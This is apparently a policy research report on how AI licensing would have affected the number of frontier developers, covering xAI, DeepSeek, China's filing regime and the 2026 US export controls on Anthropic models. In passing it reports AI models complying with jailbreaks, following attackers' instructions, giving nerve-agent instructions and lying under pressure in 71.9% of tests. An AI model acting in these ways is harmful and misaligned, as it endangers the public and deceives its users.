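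xAI could still have written the document sooner. The final version is nine pages long, and a company spending billions of dollars could have hired people to write it in a few weeks if the law had required it for Grok-3.

Grok 4 is a harder case. xAI released it on July 9, 2025 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A researcher at Anthropic called the release "reckless." He worked for a competitor, but xAI had published no results that could rebut the criticism.

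The results appeared six weeks later in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). On a test of practical virology, where human experts average 22.1%, Grok 4 without safeguards scored 60% through xAI's developer service and 71% in its consumer version. In its February draft, xAI had given 15% as an example threshold for that test, but the final framework dropped the idea. xAI relied instead on filters that block questions about biological and chemical weapons, and concluded that the overall risk was low.

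Under the strict license, xAI would have had to publish its safety report before releasing Grok 4. If xAI only had to finish writing the report, the release would have been about six weeks late, a delay that even the marginal fifth company in the entry model could survive. Nolan found that Google and OpenAI had also released models before their safety reports, so the license would have delayed some of xAI's rivals as well.

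But the filters may not have been ready either. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, claims that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at launch. Its author found that the model still gave instructions for making a nerve agent after xAI had published the card. The author also found that xAI reported no attempt by expert attackers to get around the new protections. When the author tested the request again later, it was blocked. If the post is right, an honest tester would have failed Grok 4 in July, and xAI would have needed at least several more weeks to fix it.

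Of the strict license's conditions, security could have delayed xAI the longest. In August 2025 xAI wrote that its protections were good enough to keep "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models, which is close to what the strict license requires. AI Lab Watch considered the claim implausible. xAI had given no evidence for it, had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of users' conversations, and had an engineer who, according to Musk, took the company's entire code. An auditor would probably have asked for months of work. xAI could have paid for that, so the license would probably only have delayed it.

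A company can also fail its own standard. A week after xAI adopted a voluntary framework with a limit of 50% on a test of how often its models lie under pressure, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI explained that the model was weaker than Grok 4 and meant for programming. The framework made no exception for weaker models or programming models, but because it was voluntary, it could not stop the release as a license could have.

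xAI's record improved once a law required something of it. It published its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on November 17, the day it released the model. On December 31, xAI replaced its framework with one that uses the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which took effect the next day. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) tests for biological, cyber and manipulation risks under the new framework. Having the documents did not make xAI a leader in safety, however. It fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 ranking, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

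A regulator might also have been lenient with xAI. Musk was a senior adviser to President Trump when xAI released Grok-3, and few officials would have wanted to refuse his company a license at the time.

### DeepSeek, below the threshold and outside the country

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute and about a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP, so the company would not have needed the compute license even if it had been in California. It would not have needed one for V4 Pro in April 2026 either, which used slightly under 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

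The GPT-4 license would have covered DeepSeek because its threshold is based on capability. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1's May 2025 version scored 141.7 on the capability index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from three months earlier. A capability threshold therefore covers efficient entrants that a compute threshold misses, and they often have the least money.

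DeepSeek could have written the risk programs that the GPT-4 license asks for. It already published more than xAI did. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, an OpenAI researcher who criticized xAI for Grok 4's missing documentation named DeepSeek among the companies that customarily publish theirs. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), but warned that its criteria suit Chinese companies poorly, since those companies answer to regulation at home and rely less on their own policies.

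DeepSeek's models would have had much more trouble meeting the strict license. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, evaluated three of them in 2025, and NIST published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions in a simulated environment, where they sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

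Any pass mark between 8% and 94% would have separated the two groups. DeepSeek could probably have improved the score of its own hosted service by adding filters, as xAI did. But filters can't protect downloaded weights, because whoever runs the model can remove the filters. CAISI made the same point in 2026 about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results and warned that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." An agency under him might have refused DeepSeek a license regardless of its test scores. CAISI's technical work looks more balanced than his statement. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier but found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

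If refused a license, DeepSeek would have lost its American app users and business customers. It could still have trained its models, because the training took place in China and was paid for by a hedge fund. DeepSeek also had no American investors to lose, and it gave its best models away. It would almost certainly have remained a frontier developer under all three licenses.

### Could a US license keep open weights out?

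A US license affects foreign companies mainly through the American businesses they depend on. Mistral depended on some of these, including Microsoft, whose cloud service offered Mistral Large from the day it launched. The government could have fined Microsoft for carrying an unlicensed model. Losing that channel would have hurt Mistral, which was trying to sell to large firms, although it could have fallen back on Europe.

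The obvious tool against a service like DeepSeek's app is a ban on distribution. In April 2024 Congress forbade American app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it. A popular AI app might have been just as hard to remove.

Weights are harder to control, though the government could have slowed their spread. Many people get them from Hugging Face, an American company that would have had to obey an order to take them down. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. A ban would have prevented some of those downloads. But anyone with a copy could have posted it on a foreign site, as users did with Meta's LLaMA. Some American courts have also held that the First Amendment protects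 the publication of source code, but whether it protects weights is unsettled.

Once people have the weights, they don't need the developer to run the model. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud computers it rented. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 to their own customers within two weeks of its release. A license could have forbidden that, and most companies would have obeyed, even if criminals did not.

An American cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft could also have applied for a license to offer R1, added its own filters, and taken responsibility for incidents. The agency would have evaluated the service with those filters in place, and could have tested the model without DeepSeek's help. If the agency had granted the license, American customers would have kept a cheap alternative, and DeepSeek would have kept its influence without applying itself. The strict license would allow this only if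 the agency accepted that the weights remained available elsewhere without the filters.

Refusing Moonshot an American license might have had little effect on the number of developers. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, yet after a month it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age. Moonshot became a near-frontier developer with few of the downloads that a ban could have prevented.

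Testing by foreign governments also didn't stop Moonshot from publishing its next model, Kimi K3. British and American officials jointly tested it in 2026 and found that it helped with offensive hacking without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

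Licensing American incumbents might have slowed these followers more than licensing the followers themselves. A developer can catch up through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a better one. xAI wrote in its August 2025 framework that distilling a model's written reasoning can quickly reproduce advanced abilities with far less compute, and that it was taking measures to prevent this. If the strict license had required every American developer to prevent distillation effectively, Chinese companies might have fallen further behind. Nobody has measured how much of their progress came from distillation.

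### How many would it have removed?

The GPT-4 license probably would not have stopped any of the five entrants that came within nine months of the frontier. The compute license would have applied to only one of them, xAI, which could have met its conditions.

The most likely number of entrants stopped by the strict license is still zero. xAI had perhaps a one in ten chance of dropping out, through a combination of a failed security audit, a slow agency and impatient investors. Mistral's chance was somewhat higher because it had much less money and no safety policy, but it fell out of the group in 2025 anyway. Microsoft would have met the license requirements, and DeepSeek and Moonshot would have continued their work from China.

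The strict license would probably have kept DeepSeek and Moonshot from selling their own models directly to Americans, leaving three of the five entrants able to do so. That number matters to customers, but someone worried about a race between developers cares more about the worldwide count.

These estimates assume a standard that the leading companies could meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that every company's safety policy scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. An agency that insisted on measurable limits in 2024 would have rejected OpenAI and Anthropic along with the entrants. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found a substantial gap between the three leading companies and a second tier that included xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. A pass mark just below the top three would have been the worst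 case for newcomers, but it would also have excluded Meta, an incumbent.

The companies' actual behavior is a poor guide to what they would have done under a license. xAI published Grok 4's results late because companies faced no penalty for lateness. Judging xAI by its 2025 record alone would overstate how much a license would have hurt it, so most entries in the table are delays.

The choice of companies creates a bias in the opposite direction. All nine raised large sums or had rich owners, and the five that got near the frontier were the most successful of them. Companies like these are the most likely to survive licensing. The list would omit a founder who gave up in 2024 after reading the requirements, just as the study of apps could not survey developers who had already left the business.

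A license would not have prevented the founding of the four startups that reached the frontier, because all four existed before January 2024, but it would have put their funding at risk. xAI raised nearly all its money after that date, and investors might have offered less, or waited, until it had a license. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI were all founded later, on the reputations of a few researchers and without a product to sell. Those researchers could have stayed with their old employers. If a license had kept any developers out, they would most likely have been companies like these three. None of the three had come within nine months of the frontier by September 2026, so their absence would not have changed the count.

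## What has China's filing and approval regime done to the number of developers?

China has required government approval for public generative AI services since August 2023. The number of Chinese companies within nine months of the best model rose from zero at the end of 2023 to three in September 2026. The regime probably did not stop any company that would otherwise have become a frontier developer. But it mostly tests whether a model's answers are legally and politically acceptable, and the government wanted Chinese companies to succeed.

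### Who needs approval

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the rules with six other government bodies. The rules, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), are known in English as the Interim Measures and took effect on August 15, 2023.

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A company can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without seeking approval.

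The CAC's April 2023 draft did not include that exemption. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) wrote in *平衡与发展*, a note for the law firm Han Kun, that the exemption greatly reduced the compliance burden on companies still developing a model. It also means that China has something like a deployment license but no development license. In the entry model, a one-in-five risk of refusal at deployment was enough to keep a new company out.

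A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a safety assessment and complete a filing procedure. That description is broad enough to include any popular chatbot. Officials can also inspect a service after launch. The Measures, as reproduced by c-csa.cn (2024), let them require the provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to fix a violation or the violation is serious.

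An older duty to file algorithms also applies. It began in March 2022 with rules for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. In January 2023 the government extended it to "deep synthesis," which covers artificial text, voices and images. Both the company that offers such a service and the companies that supply its technology must file, according to 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) counted 5,822 algorithms on the public register in November 2025, about 3,900 of them for generative AI services.

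### Filing a model and registering an application

The latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), describes two tracks for generative AI. A company that offers its own model applies to the cyberspace office of its province or city, and the national CAC completes the filing. A company whose product directly calls a model that someone else has filed only has to register the product, and the local office handles that alone. Both kinds of product must show users the model's name and the filing or registration number.

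A company that develops its own model has to satisfy two levels of government, while one that builds on another company's model has to satisfy only one. This gives small companies another reason to buy access to a model instead of making their own. The extra requirement probably matters little to a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

In practice, a company that files in China has to wait for an answer before going ahead, which a registration rule would not require. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* describes the authorities' review as a mandatory condition of entering the market. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) reports that Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot fully to the public in September 2023, after a filing application and government approval.

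The filing is in effect a deployment license for public services, with no limit on the number of companies that can get one, although Chinese law doesn't call it a license. The Interim Measures mention licenses separately, and providers must get one if another law requires it. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), a draft AI law that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences circulated in 2023 would have added a formal license for models on a "negative list", which nobody could deploy without government permission.

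China's regime also seems to license a service more than a particular model. etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) reports that in September 2026 official records for iPhones sold in China gained a filing number ending in 20230901, which belongs to Alibaba's Qwen service. Alibaba has released several generations of Qwen since September 2023, but the number is the same. If updates don't need a new filing, the burden falls mostly on a company's first launch. That would make frequent releases easier but also favor companies that already have an approved service.

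### What the assessment tests

Applicants have had a detailed guide since February 29, 2024, when TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It lists 31 risks. The first eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and promoting terrorism or obscenity. Another nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and, for services such as medical information, unreliable answers.

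The company starts with its training data. It samples each source before and after collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy." People then read at least 4,000 items chosen randomly from the whole collection, and 96% of those must be free of the 31 risks. The company also uses keywords and classification programs to check at least a tenth of all the data, and 98% of that sample must be free of the risks. For a model like DeepSeek's V3, a tenth would be about 1.5 trillion tokens.

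The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week, and three sets of test questions:

| Test | Questions the company must prepare | Questions drawn at random | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for each of three checks | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
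| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The three checks for safe answers use human reviewers, keywords and a classification program. The last set of questions covers subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs," so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all sensitive questions.

These numbers make the result fairly predictable. A model that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing one check of 1,000 questions, while a model at 88% has about a 3% chance. A company that tests its model beforehand will usually know whether it will pass. The company also writes the questions, and it can run the test itself or hire someone else to do it. Three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report.

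One person could complete the prescribed manual checks in about five weeks, assuming two minutes to read each of the 4,000 data samples, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal tests. Filtering all the training data and paying staff to monitor the service will cost more, but both still look inexpensive compared with a frontier training run.

Officials still have room for judgment. A company that misses a requirement can explain what it has done instead or how it plans to comply later, and the report then says the company partially meets the requirements. The document doesn't say whether such a company gets its filing. Some of the risks are also vague, such as content that "harms the image of the state."

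China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard keeps the 90% rate for acceptable answers in its main text but moves the keyword list, question banks and refusal rates to an appendix of reference methods. It adds checks for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave) and rules for models that run on a user's own device. CSET, which translated the standard, found it unclear how far China could enforce the stricter parts, given "cutthroat competition" and rapid releases.

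TC260 mentions more serious dangers only briefly. It tells providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to consider whether a model could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but none of its required tests measures these abilities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that China regulates AI output more completely than any other country or bloc it compares, but does not regulate AI agents at all.

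A model can therefore meet the Chinese standard and do badly on the tests that American officials care about. DeepSeek's models did badly when CAISI tried a common jailbreak on them. The Chinese test measures how a model answers a bank of questions and does not require testers to try such jailbreaks.

### Who wrote the standard

Howard and other critics of licensing feared that incumbents would write the rules. In China, incumbents including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and the speech technology company iFlytek helped draft the 2024 document. These companies could have asked for requirements that only a large business could meet.

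But startups also helped write these documents. Zhipu (now Z.ai), Baichuan and the company behind MiniMax worked on the 2024 document, and DeepSeek and 01.AI joined for the 2025 standard. Moonshot is not listed as a drafter of either, yet it became one of China's three strongest developers. So a company did not need to take part in the drafting to get through the approval process, although doing so may have helped it prepare.

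### How long approval takes

In February 2026, Beijing's city government said that the average filing time had fallen from four months to two. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), officials credited one-on-one guidance for applicants, which had helped 54 models complete their filings. If guidance halved the wait, much of the delay had come from applicants who didn't know what reviewers wanted or had to redo their paperwork. But the figure comes from officials promoting their own service, and companies in other provinces may wait longer.

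The fifth company in the entry model could not survive even a two-month delay if it alone had to wait. But every Chinese company had to file its first public service, and a shared delay does less harm. A new company could also earn money abroad or publish its weights while it waited, since the Measures cover services offered to the mainland public and publishing weights is not obviously such a service.

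Some applicants wait far longer than the average. Apple's filing number for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones, contains the date June 16, 2025, and Apple completed the filing on July 8, 2026. If the first date is when Apple applied, the process took almost 13 months. Apple is foreign and very large, so its wait is weak evidence of how long a Chinese startup would wait.

### The official counts

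The first approvals came at the end of August 2023. By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 30, 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

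MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025, and the 2024 row is those totals minus the 2025 additions. The February and April rows add the new approvals reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and in an earlier entry from the same source. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives the August figures, and the October figures come from the CAC.

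Companies completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations grew faster, more than doubling in 2026, which is consistent with the easier registration track drawing companies toward models that others have filed.

Other published counts measure different things. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) cites a trade publication's figure of 546 registered AI models in March 2024, only about 70 of them large language models. That figure may come from the algorithm register. It can't belong to the same series as the total of 302 at the end of the year, because a cumulative total can't fall.

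### From services to frontier developers

One developer can have several filed services, so the number of filings is not a count of developers. Alibaba, for example, has separate filings for Qwen and for its image and video service, Tongyi Wanxiang. Some filings cover versions for phones. ABC Color also warns that the totals don't equal the number of models or companies.

Company statistics don't help much either. The market regulator counted 55,000 new generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, up 28% from a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026). Yet a state research institute put China's total number of AI companies at just over 6,600 that June, according to an industry newsletter, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The first figure must include many businesses that only use or resell AI.

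About five of the companies behind the 1,245 services probably train frontier models. Four are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and ByteDance is probably the fifth. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, had over 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). The number could be as low as three or as high as eight, depending on where the cutoff is set and whether it includes companies whose best models nobody has tested independently.

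The growth in filings is good evidence that a compulsory procedure didn't close the market to ordinary AI companies. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because most filers never tried to become one. Better evidence about frontier developers is that the group near the frontier grew after the rules took effect and came to include DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023.

### Why the gate let so many through

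Zhang predicted that licensing would be an "insurmountable" barrier for many would-be entrants. China's case contradicts this as a general claim about compulsory approval, but the Chinese government had an unusually strong interest in approving companies.

The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, co-issued the Interim Measures. Another issue of the newsletter reports that in July 2026 the commission's spokesman praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for releasing open models with around a trillion parameters or more. An agency that regulates companies and also wants them to succeed has little reason to refuse them over a technicality.

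Local governments compete to have more approved models. The Beijing Municipal Government announced in January 2026 that the city had over 200 filed models, 30% of the national total (*Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity*). Beijing's officials present each approval as an economic success, whereas an American safety regulator would expect more blame for approving a dangerous product than credit for approving many safe ones.

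Cities also pay part of the cost of developing AI. Under a 2026 notice from Shanghai's economic commission (上海市经济信息化委), *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, companies can apply for three kinds of voucher, which help pay for renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data. In the entry model, such subsidies lower the fixed cost, F, and could easily outweigh the cost of a filing.

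Investors also kept funding AI companies. Beijing's AI companies raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Z.ai raised about 31.4 billion Hong Kong dollars (around $4 billion) by selling new shares, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事務所. Investors would probably have offered less if they had feared that officials would refuse or suspend these companies' services, but nobody can tell how much more they would have offered without the regime.

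*Comparative Global AI Regulation* compares China, the European Union and the United States, and says China's requirements may be the most onerous on paper. It describes Chinese enforcement as selective and reactive, with occasional punishments that are surprisingly harsh. According to the law firm's bulletin, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 violating AI products in the first phase of a campaign that it reported on in July 2026, several times the number of services and applications that had been through either procedure. Some of the products may have broken content rules after filing, but many small ones had probably never filed. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't avoid the procedure in the same way.

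### Did the regime cause companies to drop out?

Some Chinese companies have fallen behind since 2023, and Baichuan is the most useful case for judging whether the rules are to blame. It dropped out of Epoch AI's index after 2023 even though it helped write the 2024 assessment guide. It is very unlikely to have fallen behind because it didn't understand the requirements, and it was in a good position to object if it found them too expensive.

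Price competition is a more likely cause. Even a successful paid model earns less when DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot give away the weights of similar models. CSET's remark about cutthroat competition fits this explanation, though the remark was about enforcement and did not come from a study of why companies left.

A shortage of chips, due partly to American export controls, also limits the number of developers. A company without enough computing can't train a competitive model, however quickly officials approve it. Shanghai offers developers three subsidy vouchers, none of which pays for a safety assessment, and this choice suggests that developers mainly lack computing and data.

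The timing also counts against the regime as the main cause. Approvals became faster in Beijing and more numerous nationally, while prices fell and the leaders' computing budgets kept growing. If filing had been the main obstacle, the pressure on weaker developers should have eased. The regime could still have added to the commercial pressure. A company already losing money on every customer might have given up sooner because it also had to pay for content filters and monitoring staff.

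The regime most likely removed no near-frontier developers by late 2026. It may have removed one, most plausibly a startup that ran short of money in 2023 or early 2024, before the procedure had become routine and the guide to its requirements existed.

### The missing foreign competitors

The regime is very different for foreign developers. The Interim Measures apply to services provided from abroad, and the CAC can have those that break the rules blocked. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* found no foreign companies active in the Chinese market as of January 2024.

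TC260's 2024 document also required any company that built a public service on someone else's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. A Chinese startup could not lawfully offer the public its own interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 unless the model had been filed. The main text of the 2025 standard no longer has this clause, but the registration track is still only for products that use filed models.

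The rules are only one reason American models are absent from China. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and an American company that agreed to promote socialist core values would face criticism at home. The regime mainly made it unlikely that these companies would later decide to enter the market.

A foreign company can file through a Chinese subsidiary. Apple applied through one in Shanghai, and Alibaba has said that its Qwen model will be part of Apple Intelligence in China, etnet reports. The filing lets Apple sell AI features in China, but it doesn't give the Chinese public a choice of American frontier models.

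Keeping foreign models out may have increased the number of Chinese developers. The market in the entry model supports five companies. If two of them would have been American and the rules exclude those two, the remaining three earn more and there is room for two more Chinese companies. The American developers would still exist because they have customers elsewhere, so in this example the worldwide number of developers rises. Chinese customers, however, have no more choice than before and may have worse models.

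This makes it hard to credit the approval procedure itself for China's high rate of entry. A procedure that slightly burdens domestic developers but removes their strongest foreign rivals can leave the domestic developers better off. A US license open to everyone would impose the burden without that protection.

### Lessons for an American license

The Chinese procedure has features that an American agency could copy. It requires no permission to train a model, though it sets rules for the training data of models offered to the public. Its numerical pass marks are public, and local officials help applicants prepare. It also seems to let an approved service replace its model without repeating the process. Each of these features lowers the cost of entry or the risk of refusal, and none depends on what the test covers.

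China's filing procedure would be harder to copy for a license aimed at catastrophic risks. A Chinese developer can usually fix a failed content test by adding filters or training the model on better answers. If a model could help make a biological weapon, the filters would have to withstand determined attackers, and a pass rate of 90% would be far too low. A security standard strict enough to stop foreign spies could cost more than the whole Chinese procedure. China has not made either requirement a condition of filing.

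The official notices also list approvals but not refusals. The risk of refusal would look small if 1,300 companies had applied for those 1,245 filings, and serious if 5,000 had. A company might have given up after officials asked it to revise its application five times, and no list would include it.

The same rules could also produce fewer developers under a less friendly government. The Measures don't guarantee a filing to a company that passes the tests, and officials who wanted only two or three national champions could reject the others by citing the vaguer risks. Chinese officials have so far wanted more developers, but a US agency with similar discretion might not, especially after an accident.

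China may soon have a stricter approval test. In July 2026 its standards agency began work on a mandatory national standard for AI agent safety, and its planning agency promised to speed up the AI law. If either makes approval depend on whether a company can control its agents, more applicants could fail. The number of new developers after that would be better evidence of how a frontier license affects entry.

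## What happened when the US government began clearing models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its own for almost two weeks. No statute required a company to get permission before releasing a model. Both companies have since released newer models, and by December 2026 the interventions had not reduced the number of frontier developers. The interventions may have discouraged companies that had not yet started developing frontier models, but it was too soon to detect that.

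### The order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about two months after Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave security agencies 60 days to complete two tasks, one of which was a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models."

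The other was a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. A developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The government could examine the model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to those partners. The order set no limit on how long the partners could have the model before its public release.

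Under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only what agencies can do under the section, and another clause preserves whatever authority they already have under other laws.

Just Security, a legal publication, pointed out that the administration would have needed an existing or new statute to create a permit system lawfully, and that the courts would have blocked one created by order alone. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to restrict a model.

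### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

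The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government withdrew Fable over something customers could already do with older models, including one from Moonshot.

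Anthropic said the US government was among those who spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. The company still lost access to the market three days after release, when it had already paid for training.

The government backed down in steps. On June 26 it let a set of American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable's users regained access on July 1. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" to export the models or give foreign nationals access to them. Anthropic had needed an actual license for 18 days, and although the requirement legally covered only foreigners, in practice it ended American sales too.

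DW reported that Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other conditions, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models, staff to work beside its testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power for its research. A new developer would find it much harder than Anthropic did to provide the staff and computing power.

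### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it started with a small group of partners because the government asked it to. Altman, who was lobbying Congress that month against any approval requirement, called the limited release "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available quickly.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. In the announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that the government had vetted the partners and that OpenAI was acting under pressure. The government has much less control if it only receives a list of partners than if it decides who is on the list.

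Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day, after a 13-day preview.

The voluntary framework did not exist yet, so neither company was going through it. Officials shaped the release of both models while other officials were still designing the framework. That is more accurate than Reddy's claim, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, that the government used its "voluntary" system to shape the release of two models within weeks.

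### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their August 1 deadline. The White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). However, *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported that companies can submit closed models for the government to review under agreed security terms, and that the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them.

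In September more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In a letter quoted in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), they wrote that the government had a "fundamental responsibility" to share how it reviews frontier models. The White House still had not published the framework by October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

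OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-known model to go through a review after that. Altman confirmed in September, shortly before the release, that the administration had examined it. He called the process productive and stressed that it was voluntary. "But we of course did it," he told Axios. Neither side has said how long the review took or whether it changed the release.

By December the administration was also setting deadlines for companies' internal controls. On December 3 its AI task force met the six companies that had signed an accord with the White House that autumn: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments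 are public, but they do not require companies to get the government's permission before releasing a model.

Congress had not replaced any of this with a law. Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier models, and might advance it without her Republican co-author. Incoming Democratic committee chairs had also promised to investigate AI policy, so a subpoena may make the framework public.

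### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, the Center for American Progress's vice president for technology policy, argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. He concedes that no single step creates a license, but argues that the export controls on Anthropic made every later request a threat, so a company that agrees to a "voluntary" review is not really free to refuse. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Fable.

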